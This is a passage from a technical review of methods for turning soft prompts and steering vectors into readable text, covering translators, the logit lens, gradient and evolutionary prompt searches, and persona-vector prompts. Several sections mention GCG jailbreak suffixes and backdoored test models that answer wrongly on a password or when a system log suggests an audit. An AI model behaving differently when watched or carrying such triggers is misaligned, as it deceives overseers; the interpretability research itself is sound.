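InSPEcT has two drawbacks for inversion. Ramati and colleagues say its descriptions are not replacement prompts, since they don't necessarily get the model to answer with the right labels. The results also depend heavily on which layer the activations come from and which layer they go into. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 such layer pairs, and most produce nonsense, according to Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*.

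### A translator trained on many soft prompts

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill train a model to translate a soft prompt of 20 vectors into a description of the task. This translator starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model for which they made the soft prompts. Training it requires many pairs of soft prompts and descriptions, and every soft prompt needs its own dataset, so they built what they call a dataset of datasets.

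The researchers made two collections. The classification collection has 5,500 synthetic datasets, each with 500 sentences in five related classes, such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula. The translator's target is the list of class names. The general collection has 635 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of language tasks with written instructions. Its target is the task's instruction. They trained on 539 of these tasks, with ten paraphrases of each instruction, and kept 96 for testing.

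On unseen classification datasets, the translator named four of the five classes on average, a recall of 0.80. Its F1 score, which also penalizes wrong additions, was 0.68. Given a soft prompt for drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, it named all five but added harp, cello and banjo. InSPEcT scored zero on the same test.

The general tasks were much harder. The translator's instructions scored only 0.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share, in the same order, with the true instruction. InSPEcT scored 0.14. One task is to judge whether one sentence could plausibly result from another. The translator correctly gave the permitted answers as "plausible" and "not plausible" but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes.

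Kongsomjit and colleagues then used the translations as prompts. For each test task they sampled ten translations, picked the one that did best on the training examples, and scored the model's answers by their ROUGE-L overlap with the correct ones. The translations scored 0.22 and the soft prompts about 0.7, so the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's text.

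Most of the loss seems to come from replacing a soft prompt with a short instruction, rather than from poor translation. The original human-written instructions scored only 0.24 on the training tasks, and on the test tasks a quarter of the translations scored at least as high as the original. Even a perfect translation into an instruction of this kind would therefore leave most of the gap. A soft prompt is trained on hundreds of examples and encodes exactly how the answers should look, which matters a great deal when the score is based on matching words. A short instruction gives the model much less of this information.

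Some of the 0.22 also comes from picking the best of ten, since the translator scored 0.18 without this step. The selection uses the task's own examples, so it adds information that didn't come from the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) controls for this kind of problem by running its procedure with and without the soft prompt. A model that finds objects in images described them while a soft prompt was active, then summarised its descriptions into a text prompt. The text scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection, level with the best dedicated prompt search. Without the soft prompt, the procedure scored 12.2, so the vectors contributed very little, except on aerial images, where they added 4.1 points. Kongsomjit and colleagues compare their translations with a generic prompt, which most of them match or beat. A stricter comparison would use the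 text that the translator writes for a different task's soft prompt.

### Task descriptions as training labels

Nobody knows the correct translation of a soft prompt, so Kongsomjit and colleagues use the description of the task as the training label. They acknowledge that the translator learns what the task is, not how the soft prompt solves it. For example, one soft prompt for film reviews might make the model weigh the whole review, while another makes it look for the word "boring". Both would have the same label, so the translator would learn to ignore the difference.

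A score based on the official labels penalises a method for correctly reporting that a vector has learned only part of its task. This may have happened with the reviews rated from terrible to great. In one comparison, the classification translator named all five classes and InSPEcT named three, so the translator scored higher. But in Ramati and colleagues' experiments, the classes missing from InSPEcT's descriptions were the ones that the soft prompt handled badly. The two teams used different soft prompts, so we can't say which description was more faithful.

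Similarly, one soft prompt distinguished sentences about pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow with only 41% accuracy, yet the translator named exactly those five classes. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt contains the right instructions but the model is too weak to follow them. The vectors may also contain traces of the topic they were trained on, which the translator detects whether or not they help with the task.

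A translator for steering vectors would also have this fault if it were trained on the names researchers give their vectors. It would learn to output "sycophancy" for any vector with that name, even if the name didn't fit. Verbalisers trained by reconstruction avoid the problem because they are trained on how well the original activation can be rebuilt from their text.

### When text does nearly as well as the vector

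A text can reproduce most of a learned vector's effect under favourable conditions. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only its embedding, using prompts that end "Give me a {new word} answer". They did this for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and giving wrong answers. They then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description.

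The table gives the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples that each input closed.

| Behaviour | New word | Model's description | First synonym it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

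The descriptions did nearly as well as the vectors on average, without any training on descriptions. The one for wrong answers had a much stronger effect than its vector, though, and the one for "like" missed most of the effect. Single synonyms were much weaker and occasionally strange. Gemma's synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers was "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16.

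These behaviours were easy to put into words because Hewitt and colleagues had produced the training examples by prompting a stronger model with phrases like "short answer". A suitable text therefore existed before the vector was learned.

In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a model behave like a version of itself that has gone through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions without describing how to reach them. In 22 of 23 settings, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In one mathematics case, it closed 86.8% of the difference between the two models' output probabilities, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%.

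Zhang and colleagues could describe roughly what the vectors did, but instructing the model to do the same had almost no effect on this measure. The comparison is demanding because it counts the probability of every token, and a wider search might have found better instructions. Still, the result suggests that how a vector is produced affects whether text can replace it. Steering vectors made from contrasting prompts should be closer to Hewitt and colleagues' case than to this one.

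### Function vectors and the logit lens

Nearest-word projection has a counterpart at the other end of the model. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and applies it early, to the activation h at an intermediate layer:

scores = normalise(h) · W

where W is the matrix that the model uses for its output. The tokens with the highest scores are those the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers.

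*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used the lens to study function vectors, which are steering vectors for small tasks such as naming a country's capital. A function vector is the average activation for prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average for prompts without them. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf counted steering as successful if more than 10% of answers were right, and the lens as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases.

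| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The vector therefore works where the lens finds nothing in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, or about one in seven. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the vector for capitals gave the right answer 88% of the time, while the lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases. Nadaf also writes that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task on every model, but the three cases in the top right of the table appear to contradict this.

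The lens readings in the table come from unsteered activations, so they show whether the answer was visible before steering. Nadaf repeated the readings after adding the vector, and the results differed between models. On Llama, the capitals remained almost invisible to the lens at intermediate layers, even though the final answers were right. On the chat version of Mistral, the lens score for naming an object's colour rose from 1% to 92%.

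A trained decoder recovered some of what the lens missed. Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the answer from unsteered activations, and compared it with an identical network trained on shuffled answers to rule out lucky guessing. The decoder recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, where the information was present in a form that the output vocabulary can't express. No decoder recovered it in the other five.

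Applying the lens directly to the function vectors is the closest thing to nearest-word projection. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy produced fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", and on average less than 4% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. Nadaf concludes that function vectors hold instructions for a computation, not answers. That seems plausible, but the test is a little unfair because it counts only answers such as "Paris" or "Rome", when a vector that means "name the capital" might be expected to give "capital". The lens is also designed for complete activations, so it may distort a difference between two activations by normalising it as if it were a complete activation.

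Nadaf made all of these vectors from prompts containing worked examples, so a readable text with a similar effect presumably exists for each one. Failing to read a vector through the output vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that no such text exists.

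## Searching for fluent text that activates a chosen feature

Instead of trying to read a vector, we can search for text that activates it. For a steering vector v, each prompt t gets a score for how far its activation a(t) extends along v:

f(t) = v · a(t)

The search repeatedly changes the prompt to raise this score. It works equally well for any other number that depends smoothly on the activations, such as one neuron's output, and researchers loosely call any such number a feature. These searches often find text with a very high score, but making the text readable is harder. Text that strongly activates a feature also may not make the model behave as it does under steering.

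### Ranking token swaps with a gradient

Researchers have long used gradients to generate images that activate a chosen part of a vision model. This works because pixels are numbers, and a gradient shows how to change each number slightly to raise the activation. A prompt can't be adjusted in small steps like this because tokens are discrete, so there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

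The way around this, as *ADAPT* explains, is to treat the embedding lookup as a multiplication. We write each token as a long row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's number. Multiplying this row by the embedding matrix E picks out the token's embedding, exactly as the lookup does. But multiplication also accepts fractions, so the score now has a gradient, even though no real prompt contains nine tenths of "cat" and one tenth of "dog". If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at some position, then replacing token s there with token w should change the score by about

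g · (E[w] − E[s])

One backward pass through the model gives g at every position, which is enough to predict the effect of every possible swap. A 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 600,000 swaps, far more than would be practical to test by running the model on each.

The predictions are often wrong because they extrapolate the score in a straight line. Suppose each embedding is a single number x and the score is 2x − x². At x = 0 the slope is 2. The predicted gain from swapping in a token at x = 1 is therefore 2, but the true gain is 1. For a token at x = 3, the predicted gain is 6, but the score actually falls by 3. The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on some of them and keeps the best. Repeating these steps gives Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which was designed to find text that makes chat models comply with harmful requests.

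In practice, the shortlist is only a little better than guessing. *ADAPT* tested partly optimised prompts for 50 features, sampling swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest at a position. The swaps that raised the score were spread almost evenly across those ranks, although the largest gains clustered near the top. The gradient also systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. The results therefore depend a good deal on luck, and repeated runs from the same starting prompt ended with activations that differed, at the median, by a fifth of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text.

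### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

GCG on its own produces gibberish, since most strings of tokens are nonsense and nothing in the score favours the rest. Thompson and colleagues add a fluency penalty, a term that lowers the score of text a language model finds improbable:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

Here C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, and λ sets the exchange rate between fluency and activation. With λ = 2, a prompt whose cross-entropy is 1 higher must have an activation at least 2 higher to be worth choosing. No single λ suits every feature, because one feature may peak at an activation of 3 and another at 300. Evolutionary prompt optimisation, or EPO, therefore keeps a population of prompts and gives each place in it a different λ. In the experiments with Pythia-12B, there were eight places, with λ running from 0.1 to 10, and the search went as follows:

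1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one random token with a random choice from the shortlist for its position.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their true activations and cross-entropies. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ. One copy may fill several places.
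5. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all.

The search restarts every 30 rounds. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that value, and discards the other seven. This makes the population worse at first, but within ten rounds it is typically better than before at every level of fluency. A full search takes about 200 seconds on one GPU.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The feature responds to German, the prompt is "The train was late", and the population has two places, one with λ = 0.5 and one with λ = 3. The predicted gain counts only the change in activation.

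| Prompt | Predicted gain | Activation | Cross-entropy | L for λ = 0.5 | L for λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late (start) | – | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −8.0 |
| The Zug was late | +4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | −11.0 |
| The train was Deutsch | +3.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −13.0 |
| The train war late | +2.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 | −1.95 | −15.7 |
| Berlin train was late | +1.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.8 | −7.7 |

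The word "war" has a high gradient score because it is German for "was", but in an English sentence the model processes it as the English word, and the activation falls. The search can detect this only by running the model. It keeps "The train was Deutsch" for λ = 0.5 and "Berlin train was late" for λ = 3, and starts the next round from these two.

The prompts that score highest at different values of λ form a frontier, along which higher activation always comes with lower fluency. This frontier can miss reasonable compromises. For example, no value of λ ranks "The Zug was late" first, even though no other candidate is both more fluent and better at activating the feature.

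Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that lead to the word "dog" and found a tradeoff between fluency and effect. They measured the effect as the score for "dog" minus the score for its closest rival, and banned prompts containing "dog" because the search would otherwise just repeat it. At a perplexity of 72, the best prompt left "dog" 1.58 below its rival. At 208, a prompt beginning "canine not running is shown by" put it 3.24 above. Letting perplexity rise to almost 19,000 added only another 1.38, so most of the effect was available at a perplexity that is high but not extreme.

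The EPO test most relevant to steering used random directions in the residual stream, 50 at each of seven layers. With no limit on fluency, EPO found text that aligned with these directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the best passages from the Pile did slightly better than EPO's. Alignment was lowest in the middle layers, where researchers often add steering vectors. Random directions probably have no meaning, so these results may understate how well EPO would do on a real steering vector.

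EPO's results also depend heavily on the starting prompt. One neuron in Pythia responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs. One cause is that EPO changes a single token at a time. If an important word is two tokens long, replacing only one leaves a broken word, which makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never gets as far as replacing both.

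### Larger edits and a benchmark

*ContextBench* tests two ways of making larger edits. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current prompts every 50 rounds and writes new ones that follow the same pattern. EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation every 15 rounds, plus a random quarter of the others. LLaDA, a language model that fills gaps using the text on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

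The benchmark has 715 tasks, 205 of which involve features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a model that splits an activation into a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as emojis or French. The table gives results for the 102 features from Gemma-2-2B, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Activations are scaled so that 1 is the highest found in a large collection of ordinary text.

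| Source of the text | Average activation | Share of features on which it beats EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6% |
| GPT-4o, given examples and a description | 0.45 | 3% |
| Ordinary text with high activation | 0.85 | 4% |

All three versions of EPO easily beat a capable model that had to guess from examples. The two new variants improved only modestly on plain EPO, and the uncertainty ranges around the three averages overlap. The searches occasionally corrected a mistaken idea of what a feature meant. For example, one feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities in ordinary text, but the searches activated it more strongly with famous people from the past.

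The fluency requirement is loose, though. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, whereas Thompson and colleagues put the top of the normal range for short snippets at a cross-entropy of about 6. The two teams measured fluency with different models, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the text that passes this filter would not read as English.

Another 500 tasks involve writing a new sentence in a short story to change which word the model predicts at the end. GPT-4o did best on these, but it was given the target word, and EPO-Assist's helper was not. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 69% of the stories. With GPT-4o as the helper, its sentences still had an average cross-entropy of 8.46. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the sentences were more fluent, averaging 5.38, but shifted the prediction less.

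Some of the successful edits were useless as explanations. EPO just inserted the target word in eight of 20 sampled stories. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the edit was supposed to make the model call the plan "rash", but EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" mean a skin complaint.

The last ten tasks use models with a hidden trigger. Three of these models answer science questions wrongly when a password appears. EPO recovered a one-token password in about 5% of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password. A partially correct password has no effect on the output, so the search gets no signal that it is getting closer.

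### Whether a fluency penalty helps

*ADAPT* questions whether the fluency penalty helps as much as people assumed. Its search starts by building prompts from likely next tokens, in three groups that develop separately so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. It then swaps tokens, using the gradient to choose about half of the replacements and drawing the rest from the model's predictions. It adds the fluency penalty gradually, once it has found a promising area. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, this method reached a higher activation than EPO on 79% and a higher activation than GCG on 70%.

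GCG also beat EPO on 63% of the features. That comparison is a little unfair to EPO, because the GCG runs developed six independent prompts, while EPO, with the same effort, usually produced versions of a single prompt that differed in fluency.

To test directly whether fluency keeps a search from getting stuck, the researchers added a fluency penalty to GCG at four strengths, using 50 mostly difficult features. Stronger penalties consistently lowered the activation, which is evidence against the idea. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, then rated prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the feature). Adding a penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, while *ADAPT*'s prompts scored significantly higher. Among GCG's prompts, the ratings rose with activation, with a correlation of 0.645. A prompt that strongly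 activates the feature usually contains a word that reveals it, which a reader can spot even when the surrounding text is nonsense. One *ADAPT* prompt, meant to activate a feature for Marvel films and another for magnets, contains the words "Stark magnet".

This is good evidence that penalising improbable text is a poor way to make prompts informative, but it may not apply to steering vectors. The raters had an explanation and examples of each feature, so they judged whether a prompt fitted a pattern they already knew. Someone inverting an unlabelled vector has to work out the pattern from the prompt alone. Many autoencoder features also concern a word or topic, which a single token can reveal, whereas the meaning of an instruction such as "agree with the user even when they are wrong" depends on how the words fit together. The experiment also doesn't establish whether a penalty helps a search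 recover a known prompt.

### Starting from a sentence a person wrote

A search could instead begin with readable text and try to keep it readable. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, do this with a safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B. They want the instruction to have more effect on harmful requests and less on harmless ones. Let a be an activation at the last token of the user's request without the instruction, and a′ the same activation with it. They measure the instruction's strength as

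m = (a′ · a) / (a · a)

The measure m is the length of a′ divided by the length of a, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the instruction changes nothing. The search minimises the average of −m² over harmful requests plus ρ times the average of (1 − m²)² over harmless ones, so a larger ρ puts more weight on leaving harmless requests unaffected. However, m does not register any shift at right angles to a. For example, if a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 5), m is still 1 despite the large change. Dherin and colleagues report that a and a′ stay closely aligned in practice, so this limitation may not matter much.

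The search edits a suffix that follows the instruction. The suffix starts as a 26-token sentence, written by a person, that tells the model to consider the intent behind a request and decline dangerous ones. At each position, every token w in the vocabulary gets a score, with low scores being better:

score(w) = g · E[w] − γ · log p(w | the text before it)

The second term favours words that the model would expect at that point. The search samples 128 swaps, mostly from tokens with good scores, runs the model on each to get its true loss, and accepts the best swap only if it improves the combination of loss and readability. To save time, the readability term covers only the new token, not its effect on the words after it. If "New York" became "Old York", the term would count the change from "New" to "Old" but not that "York" had become surprising. Rescoring the eight most promising swaps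 in full made the text slightly more readable and otherwise changed little.

With the original instruction, the model complied with 13.8% of harmful requests in the test set and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. The suffix that the paper ranks first lowered these rates to 10.9% and 18.8%, but only the drop in harmful compliance was statistically significant. The human-written sentence alone reduced harmful compliance about as much (3.75 percentage points, on a separate set of requests), but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 6 points. The search therefore helped mainly by undoing these extra refusals.

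Requiring readable text seems to have made improvements less likely to carry over to the test set. Of the 65 readable suffixes that improved both figures during the search, 31 did so again on the test set, compared with 10 of 11 from an unrestricted search. The best unrestricted suffix, a string of fragments ending in "perishable!!!!", significantly improved both figures.

The suffixes meant to be readable are not very readable either. The top-ranked one begins "Do not respond to a request that involves I'm sorry to learn about". The most fluent successful suffix came only five steps into a search and is still mostly the original sentence. It changed both figures by less than one percentage point, and the margin of error on refusals of harmless requests was about six points. Starting from good prose helped less than one might hope because the edits that improved the score tended to break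 the grammar. However, the penalty weight γ was only 0.1, and a larger one might have preserved more of the sentence.

### What the fluency score rewards

Repetition makes looping steered text look fluent, and it is also the simplest way for a search to get a low cross-entropy without producing fluent text. Suppose a prompt consists of "quite" twelve times. The first "quite" might contribute 9 to the total and the second 6, but the model then predicts the repetition, so the other ten might contribute only 0.3 each. The average is 1.5, far below the 3.7 of an ordinary 12-token snippet. If the feature responds to "quite", this prompt also has a high activation, so no value of λ will get rid of it. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a feature that responds to "quite". Some of the most activating prompts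 were little more than that word repeated, so the paper shows less activating ones instead. *ContextBench* excludes texts with a cross-entropy below 3 to avoid such repetition.

The score also depends on quirks of the model that computes it. Gemma gives unusually high probability to fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the very start of a text, so the fluency penalty favoured them and they dominated the first position of the prompts. Shabalin and colleagues solved this by putting Gemma's usual chat formatting before the prompts.

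Even under a perfect model of English, the most probable text is not typical text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 100 flips is 100 heads, but almost no real run looks like that. Similarly, a search that maximises probability drifts towards bland, repetitive text. *ADAPT* includes an option to penalise a prompt only when its cross-entropy exceeds that of ordinary writing, which removes the reward for blandness.

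### Text that activates a feature may not cause the behaviour

We steer a model by adding a steering vector to its activations, but the score v · a(t) uses that vector as a detector. The best direction for steering can differ from the best direction for detection. A sparse autoencoder learns both kinds of direction. Its encoder's directions measure how active each feature is, and its decoder's directions are what each feature adds to the activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that the encoder's directions may not be clean representations of a concept. For example, a good detector of German might subtract points for signs of Dutch, to avoid confusing the two. Adding that direction to an activation would also push the model away from Dutch, which isn't needed to make it answer in German.

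Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the same feature in Gemma-2 models both responds to certain tokens in the input and makes them more likely in the output. For each feature, they applied the logit lens to the decoder direction and took the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is roughly how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token on the list. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse.

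One early-layer feature activates on the word "primary", so a search for text that activates it would presumably return "primary". Steering with the feature at high strength instead makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late-layer feature does make the model write about hair, but its input score is zero, so the text that activates it most strongly doesn't consist of words for hair. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. A feature may also have no associated words. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how such a feature can act by changing what a token attends to, or how much attention it draws from later tokens.

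Another difficulty is that a text can mention or display a behaviour without asking for it. One feature that Shabalin and colleagues examined responds to officials refusing to provide sensitive information. The text that activates it most is likely to resemble a news report about a spokesman declining to answer questions, and there is little reason to think that pasting such a report into a prompt would make a chatbot refuse anything.

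In one *ContextBench* experiment, however, text that activated a direction did cause the behaviour. The model in this experiment gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO failed to find the trigger by working backwards from the wrong answers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to recognise the trigger in the model's activations and used EPO to search for text that activated the classifier's direction. This text produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. A good detector was enough for this search because its direction came from texts that cause the behaviour.

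By the same reasoning, a search is more likely to find text that resembles an instruction if the steering vector came from prompts that request the behaviour than if it came from answers that display it.

Inversion also needs a different score, because maximising v · a(t) rewards going as far along v as possible, even well past the steered activation. EPO requires only a score with a gradient, so it could instead minimise the distance to the steered activation. Existing work has mostly maximised or minimised a feature. For example, *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) looks for fluent prompts that move a model away from personas such as sycophancy.

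## Prompts searched to match persona directions

EPO-style searches have also found prompts for real steering vectors, though to suppress unwanted traits rather than to invert the vectors. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) start from a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, and search for a short prompt whose activations point away from it. *Persona vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, had identified such directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and used them to monitor and control models. A prompt with the same effect would work without access to the activations, and in principle a person could read it. The prompts they found reduce error rates on most of the tests, but few are readable, and some may reduce errors by means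 other than suppressing the trait.

### Two ways to build the direction

RESGA and SAEGA differ only in how they build the direction. RESGA (residual gradient ascent) uses the ordinary difference of means between examples that show the trait and examples that do not.

SAEGA (sparse autoencoder gradient ascent) builds the direction from 20 autoencoder features. Each feature i has an encoder direction wᵢ, which the autoencoder uses to detect it. SAEGA multiplies each of these directions by how much more active the feature is when the trait is present, and adds up the results:

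v = Σ wᵢ × (average activation of i with the trait − average activation of i without it)

Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and average activations of 5 with the trait and 2 without it, while feature 2 has the direction (0, 1) and averages of 1 with the trait and 2 without it. The differences in average activation are 3 and −1, so the weighted sum of the directions is 3 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (3, −1).

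The paper gives two different accounts of how the researchers chose the 20 features. In the method description, they fix each feature at a set value and keep the ones that change the model's behaviour most. In the experiment description, they keep the features whose activation differs most between the two sets of examples. These two criteria could select quite different features, since Arad and colleagues found that few features both respond to something in the input and produce it in the output.

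SAEGA avoids a known problem with decomposing a steering vector directly with a sparse autoencoder. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this in Gemma 2 2B with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Four of the five most active features were the same as for a vector of zeros, so the result mostly reflected constants built into the autoencoder. An autoencoder also can't give a feature a negative activation, yet 51.2% of the features that responded to prompts with or without the behaviour were more active on those without it. Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the activations from the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting, which is essentially what SAEGA does, though with only 20 features.

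### The score and the search

Each candidate prompt t gets a score for how far its activation at the chosen layer, e(t), points away from v:

f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / ‖e(t)‖

This is the length of v multiplied by the cosine between e(t) and v, with the sign reversed. The score is highest when e(t) points opposite to v. The paper describes minimising f, which would do the reverse, but the full objective and the search only make sense if f is maximised. Dividing by the length of e(t) prevents the search from raising the score just by making the activation longer.

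Saini, Tang and Liu subtract the usual fluency penalty from f and pass the result to EPO, the evolutionary search by Thompson and colleagues. Their prompts are eight tokens long instead of 12, but their search is much larger, with a population of 100 and 1,000 rounds. They use activations from layers 20 to 25 of three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

When the search ends, the researchers choose the final prompt by how much each candidate changes the model's answers to validation questions. This is sensible, because the formula scores a prompt by itself, and a prompt's own activation may be a poor guide to the activations of a question that follows it. But the choice adds information about behaviour that did not come from the vector. The reported error rates also come from held-out validation questions. If these are the same questions, the results make the method look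 somewhat better than it is.

### Results on three traits

The sycophancy test measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinion. A model that ignored the opinion would agree about half the time, so 50% is neutral, and a much lower figure would mean the model had started to contradict users. The hallucination test uses multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The third test measures how often a model chooses a short-term reward over a better long-term outcome. Lower scores are better on the last two tests.

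The manual prompts were instructions such as "Answer honestly". The steering vector was the difference of means, added directly to the activations. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Trait | Model | No intervention | Manual prompt | Steering vector | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama | 72.48 | 70.50 | 54.50 | 49.86 | 49.84 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen | 86.00 | 72.00 | 79.00 | 50.63 | 49.95 |
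| Sycophancy | Gemma | 82.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 62.65 | 70.70 |
| Hallucination | Llama | 51.45 | 50.72 | 50.72 | 45.12 | 46.95 |
| Hallucination | Qwen | 45.00 | 34.78 | 36.96 | 41.46 | 40.85 |
| Hallucination | Gemma | 57.97 | 55.07 | 57.25 | 51.22 | 49.14 |
| Short-term reward | Llama | 54.00 | 52.00 | 47.50 | 38.50 | 31.50 |
| Short-term reward | Qwen | 55.00 | 46.00 | 47.50 | 38.50 | 40.50 |
| Short-term reward | Gemma | 58.00 | 38.00 | 51.50 | 34.50 | 38.50 |

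A searched prompt did best in eight of the nine rows. The exception is hallucination in Qwen, where a manual prompt beat both search methods by about six points. The paper's headline result, a fall in sycophancy from 79.24% to 49.90%, is SAEGA's average for only Llama and Qwen. With Gemma included, the average falls from 80.16% to 56.83%.

The improvements on hallucination are weak evidence. Eight of the nine figures obtained without a searched prompt match a test of 138 questions (71 wrong out of 138 is 51.45%, for example), while five of the six RESGA and SAEGA figures fit 164 questions but not 138. The methods were therefore probably tested on different sets of questions. Even if the questions were the same, the six-point improvement on Llama would be only about one standard error at these sample sizes. The 22.5-point improvement in Llama's preference for short-term rewards is too large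 to explain this way.

The result for manual prompts may reflect weaknesses in those particular prompts rather than the limits of prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte induced persona traits in two of the same models with written instructions, which scored 95.7 out of 100 on Llama 3.1 8B and 71.6 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Difference-of-means vectors scored 30.2 and 34.8 at the same level of text coherence. Suppressing a trait may be harder than inducing it, but "Answer honestly" is also rather vague. An instruction to disregard the user's opinion would have been a stronger baseline.

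The steering baseline may also have been weak because it averaged over questions that steering moved in opposite directions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how individual questions respond to steering, on 40 datasets and two older models. Questions about short-term reward fell into two clusters. In some datasets with this pattern, steering pushed one cluster the wrong way, so an average over both can show almost no effect.

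### Neutral answers and answer letters

A sycophancy score of 50% does not show that a model has become even-handed. A model would also score 50% if it guessed at random, or if it always answered "A" and the sycophantic answer was A as often as B.

When Saini, Tang and Liu replaced the persona vector with a random direction and ran the search again, the benefit disappeared. This ablation is evidence that the persona direction matters, and that not just any eight odd tokens would scramble the model's answers enough to produce the original result.

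Some of the prompts, however, work by token priming rather than by expressing the trait. They contain the wanted answer letter, which makes the model more likely to give it. For short-term reward in Llama, RESGA produced "Transition B to AThis is question" and SAEGA produced "Radi Answerologists: B You prefer". Thompson and colleagues had banned "dog" from their prompts to prevent the same shortcut.

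If a vector is made from multiple-choice answers, the search may find a prompt that matches the answer letter rather than the trait. Researchers usually randomise which letter goes with the trait, so that "A" and "B" cancel out of the average. Tan and colleagues did this but still found that the letter often predicted how well steering worked on a given question. Their vector for corrigibility worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and their vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the answer showing that awareness was A.

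Letter priming could fully explain a neutral score on sycophancy, but it explains the 31.5% error rate on short-term reward less fully. Always answering "B" would give that result only if B were correct on 68.5% of the questions. Alternatively, if Llama were biased towards A regardless of the question, a "B" in the prompt could cancel that bias and reveal the model's actual preference for long-term rewards. Retesting the same prompt with the letters swapped on every question would distinguish these explanations.

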